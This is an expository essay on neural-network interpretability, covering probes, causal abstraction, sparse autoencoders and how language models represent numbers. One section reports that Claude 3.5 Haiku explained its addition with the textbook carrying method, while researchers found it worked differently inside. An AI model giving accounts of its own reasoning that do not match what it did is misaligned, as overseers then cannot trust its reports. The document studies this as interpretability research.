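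A rock can reach the sensory grade if an observer declares that its state s1 means eighteen crates and s2 means seventeen. But the observer can't use the rock to predict Friday's stock, because they don't know what Friday's state should mean until someone has counted the crates. A prediction has to come before the event, so no one can adjust the mapping afterwards.

Yudkowsky thinks beliefs are useful because they are true, and that usefulness is a better test of truth, not the same thing as truth. He also thinks complicated matches are more convincing than simple ones. Two random letters agree once in 26 tries, while two random strings of seven letters agree about once in eight billion. For the same reason, a match can be weak at one level and strong at the next. A stray ray of light can upset the match between one receptor in the eye and one point on an object's surface, but it rarely changes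 which object a person sees.

These tests apply to a system as a whole. If the warehouse program orders well, something in it must keep track of the crates, but its success doesn't show which part does, or whether a particular byte stands for crates on the shelf or crates on the lorry. To answer that, someone has to look inside and propose a mapping, which raises the programmer's problem again.

### Probes and interventions

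Researchers can record and change every number in a trained network. Many of their mappings come from probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from the network's activation vectors. Suppose researchers give a language model thousands of sums, save the vectors, and train a probe to predict whether each answer is odd or even. If the probe also works on new sums, the information must be in the vectors.

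A probe that recovers the answer to 13 + 6 from a network's vector doesn't show that the network has worked out the answer or uses it. The vector might contain only 13 and 6, and a powerful enough probe could do the addition itself. Or the vector might contain the answer in a form that no later layer uses, so that the information is useful only to an observer.

Researchers disagreed for years about how complex a probe should be, because a very simple one may miss information that is there and a complex one may memorise the examples. Researchers tried measuring how well a probe could memorise, and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody settled the argument. Even a successful simple probe can mislead. Barman and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model in a way that made the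 last digit of a sum much easier to read off its vectors, but the model still failed at sums with longer numbers.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. For example, researchers run the network on 13 + 6 and on 20 + 6. They copy the part of the vector that supposedly holds the first number from the second run into the first, then let the first run continue. If the output changes from 19 to 26, the network was using that part as the first number.

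*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. Probes test the first condition and interventions the second. The third requires a standard of correctness, which can depend on which description of the network we prefer. If a network treats one unequal pair of numbers as equal, we can say that it tests for equality and has made an error. As with plus and quus, we could also say that it perfectly follows a more complicated rule with an exception for that pair.

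### Causal abstraction

A successful swap shows only that one part matters. Causal abstraction is stricter because it requires a network's parts to respond to interventions as the variables of a whole algorithm would. This standard is close to Chalmers's definition of implementation, with interventions used to test the counterfactuals.

The usual example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of items and has to say whether the relation within the first pair, "same" or "different", is also the relation within the second. The answer is yes for 13, 13 and 6, 6, and also for 13, 12 and 6, 7, since the items differ in both pairs. The answer is no for 13, 13 and 6, 7. An obvious algorithm compares the items within each pair and checks whether the two results agree.

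Geiger and colleagues describe a small, hand-built network that works this way. For the first pair, one unit holds the amount by which the first item exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't, and another holds the reverse. Both are zero only if the items are equal, so together they correspond to the algorithm's first variable. Two more units do the same for the second pair. To test the match, we can run the network on (13, 13) and (6, 6), but replace the values of the second two units with those from a run on (13, 13) and (6, 7). If the network matches the algorithm, its answer should change from yes to no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

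The match is less direct in networks that learn the task from examples. In one such network, Geiger and other colleagues found no groups of units that matched the variables, but they did find a match after rotating the space of activation vectors, or describing the same vectors with a different set of axes. An alignment map is a function that converts a network's own units into new variables, and a rotation is a linear alignment map.

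Allowing such maps brings back the rock's problem in a milder form. Suppose one part of a circuit records whether the first pair matches and another records the final answer, but no part records whether the second pair matches. An observer can always work out this missing variable from the other two. If the first pair matches and the answer is yes, for example, the second pair must match too. Someone can likewise calculate 6 from a device that stores only 13 and 19. The translation never loses information, so it counts as a legitimate map. But to change the invented variable, the experimenter has to rewrite the rule by which the circuit produces its answer.

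Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complicated. The assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output, and that the network is big enough for the algorithm's variables. The reason is roughly that a complicated map can recover the input from a layer's numbers, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and set the layer to a state that produces whatever output a swap requires.

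In experiments on a small network trained on the pairs task, linear maps fitted the algorithm much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With non-linear maps this difference disappeared. The theorem assumes a network that gets the answers right, but non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network whose connections were still random.

Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models. In one of their example sentences, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. They tested models of four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. For the small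 models, the fit was worse after training than before.

A randomly initialised model has learned nothing about who gives what to whom, so the knowledge must have come from the alignment map, which the researchers trained on the algorithm's answers. A successful intervention therefore doesn't guarantee that a correspondence exists in the network, because a flexible enough map can make the intervention do part of the calculation.

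### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. One reason to do so is that a later layer can easily pick out information that lies along a direction. Results from the 410-million-parameter model also give some support. The model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with its performance. The most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout, even before the model had learned anything.

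Networks don't always store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols and store each symbol's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction. This creates the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title. Researchers who insist on linear maps may miss what a network does, while those who allow any map may conclude that it does things it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable but admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument. They recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow.

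The response from Geiger and colleagues is unexpected, because Geiger helped develop the method. They accept that a network implements every algorithm it can be mapped to, even through a strange map, because the map does let someone control the network. But they hold that some implementations explain nothing. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untried inputs, and it can do this only if the map follows the way the network works. This distinction is reasonable, although it leaves "implements" meaning very little. Most people who claim that a network uses a certain algorithm mean that the algorithm also explains what the network does.

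### Random networks as a baseline

Another safeguard is to apply the same method to a network that can't have the structure being studied. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* with sparse autoencoders, which break activation vectors into many candidate features. To score a feature, researchers have a language model describe the text that activates it, then test whether a model can use the description to tell where the feature is active. A high score seems to show that the feature stands for something definite.

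Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. The interpretability scores were often similar for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

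Many of these features in random models did respond to a single word or word fragment, because a random network that receives a consistent vector for each word will pass much of that information on. The descriptions were therefore accurate, but they described the text rather than anything the model had learned. A measure of how many different tokens activate a feature did distinguish trained models from random ones. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, as one would expect if they were more abstract, but not in random models.

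In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the directions supposed to be the model's features were random and never changed. In another, they started random and could move only a little. In a third, the patterns of text that activated each feature were largely random. The table compares these baselines with ordinary autoencoders.

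| Measure, with 1 as the best score | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How well the features reconstruct the vectors | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well changing features edits the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is especially awkward because it reports the effect of interventions. Being able to steer a model with a set of features evidently doesn't show that they are the features the model itself uses.

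Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial vectors from 3,200 features they had chosen, so that they could check which ones an autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, as happens in practice, four types of autoencoder captured about 71% of the variation in the vectors. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%. A description can therefore fit the data well even when its features are not the ones that produced the data.

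A baseline can show that a score is uninformative, but it can't show that a particular feature is spurious. If trained and random versions both score 0.9, some of the features in the trained version may still be real, and researchers will need a different test to identify them.

### New inputs

Testing a mapping on new inputs is the most direct way to check that it wasn't merely fitted to old ones. This test revealed the problem in the mango experiment. When Sutter and colleagues tested their alignment maps on sentences with names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low. The maps had learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for the giver.

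Kripke's argument applies here too, though, because any set of new inputs is finite and some variant of quus will fit all of them. Barman and colleagues therefore argue that good results on a fixed set of test questions can't show that a language model has learned a rule. They propose testing whether a model can state a rule in general form and keep applying it as the cases get larger.

One test used 214 pairs of school problems with the same structure. In one pair, the first problem is about someone who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to turn this into the formula (a − b − c) × d, then apply the formula it wrote to the second problem, which is about ceramic blanks in a laboratory. Two of the models tested, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters, solved the second problems directly at about the same rate.

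| Model | Solved directly | Solved with its own formula | With its own formula and numbers on an extended scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The larger model wrote the correct formula in 191 cases. It solved 181 of those problems with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the extended scale. So writing the correct formula didn't ensure that the model could apply it.

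In another test, Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for every intermediate step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. At five digits, only 24 of the 90 correct answers came with a correct record of the steps. In the other 66, the model either reached the answer in some other way or made a mistake in the steps that didn't affect the answer. The study tested ten open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. The method matters more than the scores because it checks the procedure as well as the answer.

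Testing on longer numbers doesn't defeat Kripke's sceptic, who can describe a rule that departs from addition only after 40 digits. Failure on these tests is hard to interpret too. Barman and colleagues take a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign that a model hasn't learned the rule. One model they trained on numbers of up to 15 digits was correct about 94% of the time within that range and 0.1% of the time on numbers one or two digits longer. But the eight-bit adder follows a rule, and it fails just as suddenly when a sum passes 255. As Barman and colleagues acknowledge, tests with longer numbers measure both a system's ability to represent the numbers and its ability to add them. With the adder, we can distinguish the two by examining the circuit.

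## How language models represent numbers

Numbers are a good test of these methods because researchers know what a correct representation has to capture. Nobody can list everything a vector for "butterfly" should capture, but a vector for thirteen should reflect that thirteen is odd, comes after twelve, and makes nineteen when added to six. Researchers can check a network's vectors against facts like these for every number in a range.

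### What the model receives

Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) describes this as the common choice for modern models. The tokens' ID numbers are arbitrary, so the model starts out much like Yudkowsky's arithmetic program, whose token TWENTY-ONE had no parts to add.

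Other models, including Mistral 7B, use one token per digit. The order of the tokens then shows each digit's place value, but the digit tokens themselves are still arbitrary labels. In both cases, the model has to learn any further structure during training.

### A helix for addition

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

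They then looked at GPT-J's vectors for single numbers. After the first layer, the vectors had patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. There was also a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lay in a nearly straight line. To capture both, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed this formula for the vector of a number a:

vector(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

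C is a matrix of weights fitted to the model. The list in brackets has nine entries: the number itself and two coordinates for its position on each of four clocks, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For thirteen, the first entry is 13 and the clock hands are at 180°, 216°, 108° and 46.8°. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily in another direction traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. The paper calls this shape a generalised helix because four circles share one straight line.

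The researchers used interventions to test whether the model relies on this structure. For example, they might run GPT-J on 50 + 6, replace the vector for 50 with the vector the formula gives for 13, and measure how much the model's score for the answer 19 rises. The table shows the average rise at the layer where it was largest.

| Replacement vector | Rise in the score for the correct answer |
|---|---|
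| The model's own vector for the number | 8.34 |
| The helix formula | 7.21 |
| The four clocks without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix keeps most of what the model needs for addition, and its periodic components matter much more than its linear one. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, it had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix from the vectors hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vectors.

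"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces how GPT-J gets from the inputs to the answer. Attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, bring the helices representing the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. This method, called the "Clock" algorithm, resembles adding phases in a sine-and-cosine code. The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, so the evidence is better for the representation than for the algorithm.

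The formula also works less well for some other tasks. When GPT-J multiplied numbers by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, while the nine directions of greatest variation raised it by 6.65. The vectors evidently contain structure that the formula leaves out.

### Digits, waves and logarithms

Levy and Geva described number vectors quite differently, starting from the mistakes models make. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, but a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had just one wrong digit. If the model stored each number as a single, slightly imprecise quantity, we would expect most wrong answers to be close to the right one.

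One experiment used a separate probe for each digit, trained to predict the digit's position on a circle with ten places. Together, these probes recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe trained to predict the whole number's position on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Interventions on the digit circles had smaller effects. Moving a digit halfway round its circle should change it by five, so moving the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit that treated the number as a position on a line worked less than 1% of the time. This suggests that the model uses the digit circles, but probably along with other representations.

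The digit circles and the helix are easy to reconcile. On Levy and Geva's circle for the tens digit, the angle is the same for every number from 10 to 19, then increases by 36° at 20. On the helix's circle with period 100, the angle increases by 3.6° with each number. The two angles never differ by more than 32.4°, so a probe for one will partly detect the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves describe decimal digits as a generalised helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

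The helix also has a linear component, which is consistent with *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2025). The linear probes in that paper gave estimates that rose and fell with the true values but were rarely exact. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) attributes this imprecision to the type of probe. Its probe, built from sine and cosine waves, identified numbers it had not seen in training almost perfectly in most of the models tested.

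In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings to fit the pattern of the others, and the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. But they also found that the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B hardly follow the wave pattern, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can apparently be good at arithmetic without this pattern in its embeddings.

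Many language models represent numbers with similar wave patterns. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from three families and found that the same 63 frequencies were the strongest in every one. Within a model, a probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except the first and last. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, the researchers pushed its activations towards the wave pattern for the right one. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Because the researchers supplied the right answer, the experiment shows that later layers can use the pattern, but not that the model could have worked out the answer itself.

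*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that language models represent numbers on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 10 to 20 is about the same as from 100 to 200. Human judgements of quantity often follow a similar rule. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, distances between number vectors correlated at 0.93–0.96 with distances on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.51–0.69 for a linear scale. Size on the logarithmic scale accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distance, and the number of digits accounted for 8–15%.

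Cacioli argues that this is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches. The study found no need for a periodic code, but its choice of numbers made one hard to detect. Sixteen of the 26 test numbers were multiples of ten, which all have the same position on clocks with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The other studies used every number in a range, so the clocks were much easier to detect. A vector with 4,096 entries has room for both a rough measure of size and several clocks.

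Cacioli also tested whether Llama uses the logarithmic scale to compare quantities. The effect was largest in an early layer, where moving a vector along the direction for size affected the model's choices 4.1 times as much as moving it in a random direction, although the shift was only 2.8 percentage points. In the layer where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. Later layers may still use size in some way that this intervention missed.

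### The same spikes in every model

In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues asked how much we can infer from a periodic pattern about what a model has learned. They applied two measures to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999.

A Fourier transform can detect repetition in a model's number embeddings. To test for a period of ten, researchers multiply each number's embedding by a wave that repeats every ten numbers, then add up the results. If the embeddings also repeat every ten numbers, the terms reinforce one another and the total is large. A graph of the totals for all the periods then has a spike at ten.

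The second measure is how well a linear probe can predict a number's remainder from its embedding. The remainder after division by two shows whether the number is odd or even, and the remainder after division by ten is its last digit. Fu and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance performance and 100 is perfect.

The number representations in every model examined had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The models included GPT-2, recent models such as DeepSeek-V3, models with quite different architectures, and word vectors that predate modern language models. Even a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text had the same spikes. The counts rise and fall regularly because people write round numbers more often than others.

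To compare the two measures fairly, the researchers trained several networks on the same ten billion tokens of text. One was a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Two others, Gated DeltaNet and the much older LSTM, are recurrent networks, which pass a running summary from each token to the next.

| System | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | Score for odd or even | Score for the last digit |
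|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Count of each number in the text | Yes | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger signal at period ten than the transformer did, but a linear probe could not recover any information about last digits from the LSTM's embeddings. Looking only at the spikes would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the LSTM had learned more about last digits.

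### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved that the spikes are necessary for a readable remainder but don't guarantee one. The proof starts by sorting the numbers into ten classes by last digit and finding the average embedding of each class. The strength of the periodic signal turns out to measure how far apart these averages are:

Φ / N = the average of ‖μᵣ − μ‖² over the ten classes

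Here Φ is the total strength of the signal at periods of 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on, N is the number of embeddings, μᵣ is the average embedding of numbers ending in r, and μ is the average of all the embeddings.

If there is no signal, Φ is zero and all ten averages are the same. A linear probe trained by logistic regression, the standard method that Fu and colleagues used, then cannot beat chance, because its best fit ignores the embedding and gives every class the same probability. Their broader conclusion, that no linear probe can beat chance, is slightly too strong. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the one-number embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, but a boundary at zero sorts four of the six numbers correctly.

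If the signal is strong, the averages are far apart, but the numbers within each class may be so spread out that the classes overlap. The proof uses an embedding with a single entry:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

So e(13) is 3A + B. The table gives some values for A = 5 with a small and a large B.

| Number | Embedding with B = 0.03 | Embedding with B = 50 |
|---|---|---|
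| 3 | 15.00 | 15 |
| 13 | 15.03 | 65 |
| 14 | 20.03 | 70 |
| 993 | 17.97 | 4,965 |

With the small B, every number that ends in 3 falls between 15 and 18, and every number that ends in 4 falls between 20 and 23. A linear probe can separate the ten last digits perfectly. With the large B, the embeddings run in numerical order, so the last digits repeat from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches and assign one digit to each. Within a long stretch, every last digit is about equally common, so the probe gets at most 10.9% of the thousand numbers right, compared with 10% for guessing.

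The signal at period ten is equally strong in both cases. Changing B moves all ten class averages by the same amount, so the distances between them stay the same. With large enough A and B and a long enough list of numbers, the signal can be as strong as we like while the best linear probe's accuracy stays as close to chance as we like.

In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit differed from one another most along the directions that should have separated the digits. The best ratio of variation between classes to variation within them was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, raised the LSTM's score to 85 for odd or even and 39 for the last digit.

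The embeddings with B = 50 still contain the last digit, because each number has its own place on the line and a lookup table could recover the digit. But a later layer couldn't get it from a simple weighted sum. The LSTM's thousand embeddings match the decimal system as a group, but we can't read the last digit linearly from individual embeddings.

### What training has to supply

Fu and colleagues then changed the training text to see which parts made remainders readable. All the transformers in this table had nearly the same spikes.

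| Training condition | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can influence one another | 77.2 |
| The model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72.0 |
| No number can influence another | 45.0 |
| The model sees two tokens at a time | 40.6 |
| Sequences of numbers from other documents replace the original ones | 28.8 |
| Random numbers with the same overall frequencies replace the original ones | About 0 |

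The frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce spikes. For the remainders to be readable, the model also has to learn from the words and other numbers near each number. No single source of information accounts for the whole effect. The result also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's connections. With a different optimiser, the transformer's score on the original text fell from 85.4 to 72.1.

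Models can also learn remainders from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on additions of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokeniser split into groups of three. If the last groups of the two numbers are 700 and 600, the last group of the answer is 300, with 1 to carry. The model therefore has to learn addition that wraps around to zero at 1,000. Because 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000, the remainders after division by these numbers follow the same wrap-around pattern, and the probes recover them almost perfectly.

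When every number and every sum fitted into a single token, no sum wrapped around and the remainders could not be read from the models' representations. One of these models still learned to add pairs of numbers it had not seen. This result, like that for OLMo 2 32B, suggests that the usual code for numbers is only one way to do addition.

Models trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead, so the periods 2, 5 and 10 have more to do with decimal notation than with numbers themselves. A number's remainder after division by seven is as much a fact about it as whether it is odd, but the probes couldn't read that remainder from the embeddings of seven of the eight large models tested. The exception was DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, with a score of 84.4.

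A model doesn't necessarily use a remainder that can be read from its representations. In another test, a model trained on the original text learned long additions faster than one trained on the same text with random numbers. But randomizing the numbers also removed everything else the text might teach about them, so the remainders may not have caused the difference. The interventions on the helix are still the best evidence that models use periodic codes.

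### How Claude adds and how it explains its answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a replacement model that approximates Claude's calculations with 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested their explanations by changing features in Claude itself.

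Researchers found that a language model uses two parallel processes for sums such as 36 + 59. One estimates roughly how large the answer is. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. If the estimate is in the nineties, the answer must be 95. The helix similarly separates a number's approximate size, given by its line and its clock with period 100, from its last digit, given by the clock with period 10. But the feature for 6 and 9 looks more like an entry in a memorised table than the turning of a clock.

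When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, then add the tens. The explanation is correct as arithmetic but doesn't describe what the researchers found inside the model. In its summary of the research, Anthropic asks whether Claude's written reasoning shows its actual steps or is sometimes "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion", and this example is closer to the second. A likely reason is that the training text contains many explanations of carrying but no description of how this network adds.

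Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to publish successful cases. The result therefore shows that this mechanism exists, not that Claude always adds this way. But it does mean that we can't learn how a model represents numbers by asking it, because even on a simple sum, Claude's good textbook account of addition didn't match how it had added.

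### How much of a concept of number

A vector on the helix is much more than a token named THIRTEEN, because it has parts the model uses to work out sums. A concept of thirteen should also be the same across situations. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts text and images. The researchers gave it additions and subtractions with the same answer, such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39, either as text or as a picture of the text.

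For each type of problem, the study found 22 directions in the model's activations that controlled the answer. When directions for text were applied to the same operation in images, or vice versa, they had on average only 53.2% of the normal effect. Rotating and rescaling the directions raised this to 91.4%. The model therefore arranges numbers in much the same way for text and images, but along different directions.

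Tests of this arrangement show that the model had worked out the whole answer before it wrote any of it. Thirteen of the 22 directions had almost no effect on the first digit of the answer. But when Juan and colleagues used those thirteen to replace 52 with 57, the model still began with 5 and then usually continued with 7. Across such tests, the second digit changed as intended 77.6% of the time. The helix is probably not the full explanation in Gemma, because the directions most similar to the helix's waves accounted for only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

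These pictures showed numerals rather than groups of objects, however. The closest evidence about counting comes from *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), which examines how Llama 3.1 8B tracks the number of characters in a line of text, which it needs to do to break lines at the right length. Its vectors for this count also lie close to a helix, which captures 69% of their variation. The model has to compute this count because no numeral in the text states it. But the similar shape doesn't show that the model represents a line of eighty characters and the numeral 80 in the same way. Researchers could test this by moving a vector from one task to the other and checking whether it still works.

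Some evidence suggests that models also use their number skills outside ordinary sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year. However, Cacioli found that "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" have clearly different vectors, and that Llama and Mistral did no better than chance when comparing durations in mixed units. The difficulty may have been in converting the units, but someone with a good grasp of quantity should be able to do that.

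These results show that the models studied have a representation of whole numbers, at least up to about a thousand, that they can use for arithmetic. In Gemma, it has a common structure across text and images. The representation is much more than a name in a semantic net, and it connects to more of the system than the number in an adding circuit does. But much of its structure comes from decimal notation, and features such as the last digit belong to the written numeral 13, not to a group of thirteen crates. None of these experiments tested whether the vector a model uses to add 13 and 6 also helps it to recognise thirteen crates.

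## Finding concepts inside neural networks

Researchers can check vectors that represent numbers against arithmetic, but they have no comparable standard for most concepts. A developer can print every connection strength and activation vector in a language model, much as an engineer can list every voltage in the warehouse computer, but even this complete record doesn't show which numbers belong together or what they stand for.

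Suppose a layer with two units produces the vector (3, 4) for the word "butterfly". We could describe this as one feature with strength 3 and another with strength 4, or as a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5. Both descriptions reproduce the vector exactly. To choose between them, we need either an assumption about how networks store features or evidence about what later layers do with the vector.

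### Features as directions

The usual assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes each feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. The further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. An activation vector x is then a sum:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a vector of length 1 that gives a feature's direction, and each f is the strength of that feature. The vector for "butterfly" might combine directions for insects, wings and nouns.

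A later layer can read a feature by taking a dot product, multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. The dot product of (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) is 1.8 + 3.2, or 5. Neural networks constantly compute weighted sums like this, which is a good reason to expect them to store information in a form that such sums can recover. Probes give some direct support for this. In 2023, for example, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to predict geographical locations and dates from a language model's vectors.

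### More features than dimensions

A layer with 768 units has at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model surely needs more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra features by using directions that are only almost at right angles.

Three features can share two units if their directions are 120° apart: (1, 0) for "crate", (−0.5, 0.87) for "lorry" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "butterfly". The table shows the dot products that a later layer would get.

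| Features present | Vector | Reading for "crate" | Reading for "lorry" | Reading for "butterfly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Crate and lorry | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If this network sets negative values to zero, as many do, it recovers a single feature perfectly. When two features are present, it identifies the right pair at half strength, but when all three are present, it detects none of them. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. That is plausible for language, since any given concept, such as butterflies, is absent from most sentences. Larger layers also make superposition easier. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size, compared with 0.5 here.

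The drawback is that a network's individual units, which researchers call neurons, become hard to interpret because each one takes part in many features. The hypothesis seemed to explain why researchers kept finding neurons that responded to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

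### The sparse autoencoder

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to recover those directions from the vectors. To do this, they train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, which works in two steps.

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of strengths:

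f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of weights with one row for each candidate feature, or latent. The encoder takes the dot product of x with every row and adds an adjustable offset, b_enc. The function σ then sets negative results to zero, and in some designs weak positive ones too, which leaves most of the results at zero.

The decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from the list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

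Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds the results, as in the linear representation hypothesis.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes using many latents. S(f) is often the sum of the latents' strengths, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some designs add a third term that reactivates unused latents. After training, researchers look at the text that activates each latent and give the latent a name, such as "Albert Einstein".

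Leask and colleagues trained eight of these autoencoders on one layer of the smallest GPT-2. The number of latents, known as the dictionary size, ranged from 768 to 98,304, but on average only about 35 to 44 were active at a time. The largest dictionary had less than half the reconstruction error of the smallest.

Even a small reconstruction error can matter. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated the effect of replacing a language model's vectors at one layer with the reconstructions from a leading sparse autoencoder. The model usually became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, so the latents leave out information that the model uses.

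### Do the latents depend on the dictionary?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the features the model really has. Leask and colleagues call such a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

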